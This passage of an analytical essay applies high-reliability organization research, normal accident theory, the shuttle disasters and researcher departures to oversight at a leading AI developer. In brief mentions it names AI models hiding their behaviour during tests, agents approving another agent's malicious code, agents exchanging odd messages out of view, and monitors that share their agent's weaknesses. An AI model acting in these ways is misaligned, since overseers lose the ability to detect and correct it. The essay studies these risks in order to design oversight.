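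It is harder to test whether staff feel free to speak. A lack of complaints may mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to complain. An outside body could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues over several years. After each incident, it could measure how long the first warning took to reach someone with the power to stop the work.

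Leaks may take even longer to discover. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, more than four years after he gave away the bomb's design, so a year without a known leak would be weak evidence that the reviewers had kept the project's secrets. The developer could put slightly different harmless details in each reviewer's documents and watch for those details outside the project. This method would also help the developer identify a whistleblower, so the independent official should keep the record of who received which version.

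## Whether central command can live with error detection from below

A reviewer who finds a danger still has to get the work stopped. On the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop work, although the ship has one captain and a strict system of rank. Carriers are therefore some of the best evidence that an organization can carry out orders reliably and still have its junior members catch mistakes.

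Researchers based at Berkeley began studying high-reliability organizations in the 1980s. They started with carriers, air traffic control and a Californian company's electricity grid.

### Who can stop a landing

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that they expected salutes and formal orders aboard the carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, and often found them, but not during flight operations. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing and bargaining across departments. A superior settled the matter by direct order only when they reached an impasse, which was rare.

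Events on deck can move too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to suspend flight operations at once if he sees something dangerous. His superiors may criticize his judgement afterwards, but they do not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

The crew also check one another constantly. A carrier stops each landing plane with cables attached to four engines below deck, and separate teams set the engines for the plane's weight. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the teams confirm the settings. By April 1987, planes had landed on the *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting mistake had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven such mistakes in the whole fleet in twenty years.

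The sailor's power does not weaken the captain's command much, because he can stop an operation but cannot launch a plane or choose a target. Using it also serves the captain's own goal of landing planes safely. The carriers are therefore good evidence about error but weak evidence about abuse, since a captain who meant to misuse his ship would have no reason to congratulate the sailor who stopped him.

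The freedom to stop did not extend to the whole ship. Karlene Roberts notes in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original research covered parts of larger organizations, and those parts were not necessarily typical of the rest. The navigation bridge followed more formal rules than the flight deck, and she thought it would benefit from the deck's approach. The *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego in 1985, perhaps partly because the Navy had combined two exercises.

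Rochlin and colleagues also found the Navy reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might be free to halt a run that is going wrong but unable to persuade anyone that the launch date is too early.

### Air traffic control and five principles

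*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) describes how authority shifts in air traffic control. When traffic is light, supervisors and standard procedures govern the work. When it is heavy, colleagues gather around the busiest controller's radar screen to look for conflicts he might miss, and supervisors help instead of giving orders. In an emergency, everyone takes up duties they have rehearsed, so they do not have to work out who is in charge.

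Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized what such organizations do in five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure means treating small problems as warnings. When a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, commanders sent the planes already in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. They commended him at a ceremony the next day.
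- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the first explanation. An investigator who hears "operator error" would ask why the mistake had looked right to a trained operator.
- Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening now, as the people who listen to the landing settings do.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from failures. Carrier officers learn several jobs so that they can take over from one another.
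- Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, as air traffic supervisors do when a controller is busy.

IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, uses these principles to examine its members' work. Another study of air traffic control, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, reports a gap between the theory and practice.

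APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, warned hospitals that a culture of reliability can collapse within hours. Its example was the American submarine *Greeneville*, which surfaced under a Japanese training ship in February 2001 during a demonstration for civilian guests, killing nine people on the ship. Two crew members whose job descriptions required them to question the commander had not done so.

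### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would eventually have serious accidents however hard people tried to prevent them. He developed this view, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Perrow worried about systems whose parts interact in complex ways that designers cannot fully foresee, and which are also tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack and one failure quickly causes others. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that the accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, each easy to handle separately. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong.

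Tightly coupled systems need central command because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. When these systems are also complex, they need local control too, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for a system to be centralized and decentralized at once, and he found that managers usually erred towards centralization in practice.

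High-reliability researchers answer that leaders can set the goals centrally and leave many decisions to others. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of their theory, includes both having leaders who consistently put safety first and giving authority to the people closest to a danger. If everyone has learned the same priorities, a junior employee will often do what the leader would have done. Those priorities are easier to teach on a warship, where the crew live and train together for months, than in a company.

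Stopping also avoids much of Perrow's dilemma. A sailor who sees a man in the path of a landing plane does not need to understand the whole ship to stop the landing. The dilemma is harder when the safest action is not obvious. At Three Mile Island, operators reduced the emergency cooling water because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. An AI engineer who sees agents exchanging odd messages can safely halt their run. But if the agents are defending a hospital's network, she may need to know what other teams know before deciding whether to shut them off.

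Air traffic control may be a poor model for such a case. Controllers keep planes miles apart, and according to Perrow's entry, separation rules and narrow routes made the system less tightly coupled. Nobody has found a comparable way to keep AI agents apart, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the findings on high reliability are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

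### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the record of American nuclear forces. The forces should have been a favourable case for high-reliability theory, because they had money, discipline and a strong reason to avoid accidents. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, says Sagan found a hidden history of close calls in formerly classified archives.

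One of his cases concerns the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. From 1961 the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was under attack. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. In January 1968 seat cushions near a heating vent caught fire, and the plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar instead, the warning centre would have lost contact with both the radar and the crew who were supposed to explain the loss, which could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

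The bomber was a backup, and it gave the warning system a new way to fail. Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* argues that adding redundant safety devices to complex organizations often produces hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. An AI monitor trained the same way as the agent it watches might have this weakness.

Safety exercises can cause trouble too. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens and looked like a massive Soviet attack. The Hugging Face attack also began during a test.

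Sagan also found that secrecy and blame made it harder to learn from near misses. Because of secrecy, one unit might never hear what had gone wrong in another, and people who expected blame had a reason to omit things from their reports. The sailor who reported his lost tool had much less to fear. Perrow adds that blaming an operator is convenient for managers, since they can retrain or replace the operator without redesigning the system.

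Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the evidence better. However, no accident involving an American nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. High-reliability theorists can count each near miss as evidence that the safeguards worked, while Sagan saw many as signs of danger. It is unclear from the record how much was skill and how much was luck. The carriers have a similar weakness as evidence, because researchers chose to study them for their good safety record.

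### Two shuttles and the warnings below

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, one told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew its objection.

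Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

McDonald had less power than a sailor on a carrier's deck. He could refuse to sign, but this did not stop the launch because someone else could sign instead.

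O-rings had come back damaged from earlier shuttle flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable to NASA. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that schedule pressure had also reversed the burden of proof, so people who wanted to delay *Challenger*'s last launch had to show that it was unsafe. The shuttle program had completed 24 successful flights before then. Even if each had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been 38 percent.

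In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of NASA's space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and tried to get military images of the wing in orbit. The manager who chaired the mission team asked who required the images, found no formal requirement and ended the effort. The engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an angry email about the decision but never sent it. Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers treated the damage as something to repair after landing. On 1 February the damaged wing failed as *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven people aboard died. Investigators later thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had recognized the damage early enough.

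Rocha and his colleagues needed the power to find out how badly the shuttle was damaged. It was already in orbit, so they could not have prevented the damage by stopping anything. An AI engineer may likewise need the right to order an expensive test or read another team's transcripts before she knows whether to call a halt.

Perrow did not count *Challenger* as a normal accident because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Better rules might therefore have prevented it, which makes the case more useful to an AI developer. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that permission to raise a concern is not enough, and that the organization must also agree beforehand to treat the concern as decisive rather than argue about it afresh each time. Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to win such an argument.

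### Which conditions AI developers meet

High-reliability organizations get frequent feedback. An aircraft carrier's crew may set the landing engines as many as a thousand times on a busy day. AI developers run so many agents that they also learn quickly about small failures, but they have little experience of the worst ones. If each large training run had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, a company would still have a 55 percent chance of completing 30 runs without one. Its clean record would be weak evidence of safety, especially if its models could hide their behaviour during tests.

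Technology is also much less stable in AI than it was in the Navy. Rochlin and colleagues watched sailors track radar data with grease pencils, because the Navy changed proven methods only after a unit had demonstrated something better at sea. AI companies often replace a model within months. The Navy did adapt to big changes after 1946, including jets and angled decks, but many people died while it learned. In 1954, American naval aviation lost more than 700 aircraft and 500 lives. An AI developer cannot learn this way if its first serious accident might be irreversible.

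It is harder to judge whether AI companies make safety a shared priority. Barkett and colleagues think competition has reversed the burden of proof in AI, as schedule pressure did at NASA. They admit that their evidence, such as resignations and rewritten safety policies, would also fit companies learning from experience. They also admit that AI developers are more aware of the risks than NASA was. They suggest checking whether changes to safety policies follow new safety evidence or competitive events. By that test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make pausing depend partly on its lead over competitors looks worrying, although the company gave a safety reason for it.

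The last condition is a willingness to leave some capacity unused. Units on an aircraft carrier normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another unit fails. Alfred Marcus and Mary Nichols studied two nuclear plants over several years for *On the Edge* and concluded that organizations can drift towards disaster unless they keep enough resources to learn from unusual events. A company that puts every engineer and chip into its next model will have little left to investigate odd behavior in the current one.

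A dominant developer would have an advantage here, because it could leave chips idle for a week without falling behind its rivals. In Perrow's terms, a long lead loosens the coupling between the developer and its rivals. But leaders without close rivals can still put themselves under pressure. In 1986 no one else was close to launching a space shuttle, but NASA was under pressure because it had promised more flights than it could deliver.

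### Who noticed first

The AI incidents of 2026 included warnings that people close to the work, or their monitoring systems, raised before the company acted.

| Case | First warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tool on the *Carl Vinson* | The sailor who lost it | Commanders stopped landings until the crew found it |
| *Challenger* | Thiokol's engineers | Their managers overruled them, and NASA launched |
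| *Columbia* | Engineers who watched the launch film | A manager ended the attempt to get images |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | An internal team, in late May | Leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know about the message board |
| Anthropic's faulty training environments, 2026 | Automated monitors | Human reviewers dismissed the warnings |

OpenAI's later rule, under which teams must pause unless they disprove a serious alarm within 30 minutes, comes close to what Kroll and colleagues recommend. The company has decided in advance how to respond to an alarm, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. But the rule takes effect when a monitor raises an alarm. An engineer who notices something the monitors have missed would also need the right to trigger the 30-minute deadline.

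Barkett and colleagues would go further and make the authority to halt a release independent of the authority to ship. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and the objections would also go to someone outside the chain of command of those who want to release the product. Under such a rule, McDonald's boss could not have signed in his place.

A dominant developer could combine these rules with a single director, who would set the goals, choose the projects and order long pauses. Anyone else on shift could call only a short halt, because some alarms would be false. A carrier's crew can usually resume landings soon after a mistaken stop, but restarting a large training run may be much more expensive.

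Written authority may also mean little if nobody dares to use it. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. They recommend that AI organizations rehearse recognizing and responding to failures. For example, a developer could put a harmless but obviously wrong signal into a small training run and see whether the newest engineer on shift stops the run without first calling her manager.

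If AI agents take over the junior work, they will often be the first to see a fault. A developer could train them to stop and report it, but would have to test whether they do so when another agent caused it. In the July attack, agents approved another agent's malicious code.

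## Whether dissenters who leave erode the lead

An engineer who has the right to halt a training run may still lose the argument about restarting it. She can then keep objecting, keep quiet or resign. In AI, if enough well-known colleagues resign with her, they may be able to raise a billion dollars and start a competitor.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people stay and argue for longer. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organization may lose its best criticism.

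Hirschman saw this on Nigeria's railways, which did not improve even as they lost business to trucks, because the customers most likely to complain had already switched and the state covered the losses. He also thought that some monopolists were glad to lose their most vocal critics. An AI director might feel the same about a head of safety who keeps calling halts, but might regret her departure if the nearest rival hired her.

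### The companies that leavers founded

Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Contrary Research also reports a disagreement over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

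Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* describes a conflict between his work on alignment and Sam Altman's priorities. He also had a scientific reason to leave, because he expects diminishing returns from enlarging today's models and wants to try a different method (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*).

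Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. She founded Thinking Machines Lab a few months later. Its main product helps customers adapt existing models to their own needs.

Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, co-founded the most prominent new company of 2026. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that he and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. He mentions no quarrel with Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop. The company has already run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

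| Company | Where the founders came from | Main stated reason | Money raised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Safety | $141 billion by June 2026, then over $100 billion at its listing | Roughly level with OpenAI |
| SSI | Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 | Safety without commercial pressure | About $7 billion | Just over 50 staff; no product by late August |
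| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati left OpenAI in 2024 | Her own exploration | $2 billion at first; preparing to raise $5 billion more | Over $100 million in annual revenue |
| Discovery Loop | Google, 2026 | AI for science and engineering | $1.2 billion | 43 staff; early results shared with a few companies |

The figures for Anthropic's earlier fundraising come from thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives SSI's total, and Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones* gives Thinking Machines' revenue and first round. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, slightly more than the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was hoping to raise money.

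Many people who leave do not compete to build the most capable general model. Investors valued TypeSafe AI, co-founded by a former OpenAI researcher, at $7.5 billion in October. Its model produces probabilities for automated decisions rather than generating text, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) describes another departure in which OpenAI lost a researcher but gained no direct rival.

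### Safety, money and impatience

People rarely leave for one reason, and they choose which to announce. Few say publicly that they left because a colleague got the credit for their work. Sutskever had a safety dispute, a new research idea and a damaged relationship with his chief executive, so nobody can say how much each contributed to his departure.

Money seems to matter more in departures from the new companies than in their founding. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) links Thinking Machines Lab's loss of several leading engineers to much higher pay elsewhere. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reports that a third of the team has left, some of them for Meta. Two co-founders, Lilian Weng and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. SSI also lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta.

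Some people leave because they think the company is too cautious. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most language models, resigned from Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He co-founded Character.AI, which released one. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology in a deal that brought him back. A leader that halts for a year on the advice of its safety staff should expect to lose people like Shazeer as well as people like Amodei, and its most impatient researchers may be the ones who leave.

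Others leave without founding a company. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned the same year with a public warning. The State of AI reports his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. His resignation was also a way of voicing dissent, and it did not give any rival a research team.

### Five days in November 2023

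OpenAI's board tried to use a formal check on Altman in 2023, but employees defeated it by threatening to leave. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its six directors could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November four of them, including Sutskever, fired Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave few details. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying, and that Murati had supplied much of the evidence.

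By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a new research group and said it would hire anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

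Staff who resign usually lose access to the models and chips they need. Microsoft could have provided both to the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so they could plausibly have carried on with little interruption. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Globes credits the investors with Altman's return. The investors certainly pressed for it, but a company without staff would have been worth little to them, so their pressure and the staff's threat reinforced each other.

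It is less clear whether the outcome was bad for safety. A law firm's 2024 review concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. The employees may therefore have corrected a poor decision, but they could not have known that at the time because the directors had not shown them the evidence.

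OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman but needed the staff's consent to make the removal last. A board in this position should be ready to explain its decision on the first day, and should find out beforehand whether a supplier or investor would hire everyone who objects. It may also do better to block a particular training run than to dismiss a popular leader, since fewer employees would resign over one run.

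Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes an independent trust that can elect most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. thezvi notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees who sided with the founders might therefore be able to overrule it without threatening to leave.

Employees who left a dominant developer would have no equally advanced developer to join. The board could therefore dismiss a director with less fear of a walkout, but employees could not use the threat of a walkout against a director who abused her power.

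### What leavers can take with them

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an engineer can resign from one San Francisco laboratory on Friday and join its rival on Monday. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff not to work for a competitor for up to a year, about seven times as long as a typical lead in 2026. Such agreements seem to make people less likely to change jobs. After Michigan began allowing them in 1985, its inventors changed jobs less often than inventors in comparable states, according to research by Matt Marx and colleagues.

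Trade-secret law still applies in California, but it is much better at keeping departing employees from taking files than from using what they remember. Before Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016, he downloaded about 14,000 files. Uber, which bought his new company, later settled the lawsuit with shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. If he had left with only the knowledge that one approach worked and three others had failed, Google would have found it much harder to prove theft, and that knowledge could still have saved a competitor months.

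Shares slow departures for a while, because an employee normally earns them over several years and forfeits any she hasn't yet earned if she leaves. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* notes that vesting conditions and staged limits on sales will also delay when Anthropic's staff can cash out. Once they can, the shares may have the opposite effect, because a rich employee can afford to resign or fund a start-up. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

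Investors can also carry information. 余 reports that Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's secret research before investing, and Nvidia does business with most of SSI's rivals. A confidentiality agreement might protect the details, but Nvidia would still know that the approach looked promising.

A classified state project could impose much stricter limits on researchers who leave. Former intelligence officers need approval before publishing anything about their work, and they can go to prison for revealing secrets. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. A similar rule for AI could stop a researcher from using her own ideas at another company.

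The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He later recalled that security officers suspected him of spying and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure neither helped a rival nor made his colleagues reconsider. Strict security rules might also put off recruits, particularly foreign researchers who could struggle to get a clearance.

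### How much of a lead a departure costs

A developer's lead depends on how close its nearest rival is, so dissenters who start a new company have no direct effect on the lead while that company is far behind the rival. Dissenters who join an existing competitor can reduce the lead more, even if their departure attracts less attention.

Suppose a developer has a 12-month lead, four months of which come from research ideas that nobody else has. A team that knows half of those ideas leaves, and its absence slows the developer by 5 percent for a year. If the team joins the nearest rival, it also makes that rival 5 percent faster.

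| Where the team goes | Lost through ideas | Lost through slower work | Lost through a faster rival | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest rival | 2 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months | 8.8 months |
| A new company far behind | None at first | 0.6 months | None | 11.4 months |
| An independent evaluator | None, if it keeps the secrets | 0.6 months | None | 11.4 months |

The 5 percent is a guess informed by a study in which Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent. A company's loss could be smaller, because a large company may replace people more easily than a small group of co-authors can, or larger, because a team that leaves together may be more valuable than one star scientist.

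Dissenters who leave can't take the company's computing power with them, and getting enough of it is probably the largest barrier for a new company. Anthropic had committed about $895 billion by the end of September, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. By the summer, SSI had raised about a twentieth as much money as Anthropic. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, if SSI also had a twentieth of Anthropic's computing power and used the same methods, it would take almost three years to reach Anthropic's current level. If Sutskever's different method were ten times as efficient, it would take eight months.

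SSI is also trying to close the gap with money. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

Of the leavers' companies in the table, only Anthropic has become a leader's closest rival. In March 2024, about three years after the company was founded, its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Google had released a model of roughly GPT-4's standard the month before, so OpenAI's long lead might have ended around then anyway. Several of Anthropic's founders had already published some of their most important work, on how models improve with scale, while at OpenAI.

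These cases are weak evidence of how much a typical departure slows a developer, because journalists write about start-ups that raise a billion dollars, not about the researcher who changes jobs and tells her new manager which experiment to skip. Nobody outside the companies can tell how quickly OpenAI would have progressed if the staff it lost had stayed. A better estimate would come from comparing teams that lost people with similar teams that did not, using records that only the companies have.

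### Keeping critics or making rivals

Listening to objectors could protect a lead. Suppose a leader who ignores them has a 30 percent chance each year of losing a team to the nearest rival, and one who listens has a 10 percent chance. If each departure shortens the lead by 3.2 months, as in the example, listening saves an average of about 19 days of lead a year. A review process that delays work by less than that each year would still leave the leader further ahead than ignoring objectors would, even if it never caught a mistake.

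But listening to dissenters can help them form a faction. Before they left OpenAI, Anthropic's founders had led major research projects and worked closely together, so they already had much of what a new company needs. If the director followed Alexander George's advice and gave the head of safety her own analysts and computing budget, her team could move to a new company more easily.

Suppressing the faction would not remove this risk, because its members could still talk privately and would have more reason to leave. A safer course would be to support the team but keep the latest model's files and the largest chip clusters under separate control. The director could also rotate some researchers between teams, though this would make the safety team less independent.

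If AI systems take over most of the research, a departing team will take with it fewer of the practical skills that the leading developer needs. One person could still take a crucial method, but the director might no longer care whether her human staff stayed. She would then behave more like Hirschman's contented monopolist than like the OpenAI board, and objectors would need formal rights because threatening to leave would not influence her.

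### Rivals founded by dissenters as a check

A dissenter who starts a company can refuse things that her former employer accepts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, they could have objected, but Altman would have made the decision. But OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the government still had a supplier despite Anthropic's refusal.

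Competition also helped expose problems in 2026, as when Anthropic searched for its own security incidents after OpenAI disclosed one.

Yet a company founded for safety still has to compete. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company has already withdrawn its earlier promise to pause. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum accuse Anthropic's leaders of breaking the promise on which they founded it. The critics also think the company feels pressure to live up to its values because it wants to keep its staff, which suggests that the threat of exit can restrain a company founded by dissenters too.

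These rivals are also not fully independent of the companies their founders left or of one another. Alphabet owns shares in Anthropic, SSI and Discovery Loop, and it supplies Anthropic with computing power. A dominant developer that held similar stakes could discourage a breakaway company from challenging it.

A rival strong enough to replace the leader also leaves it little time to pause, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single leader to have that time. A rival a year behind would be a weaker check, but it could still examine the leader's claims and hire its critics. Evaluators could do much of this work without joining the race, if they could attract the people who leave. Hiring them would be expensive. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic offers staff software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, before any shares.
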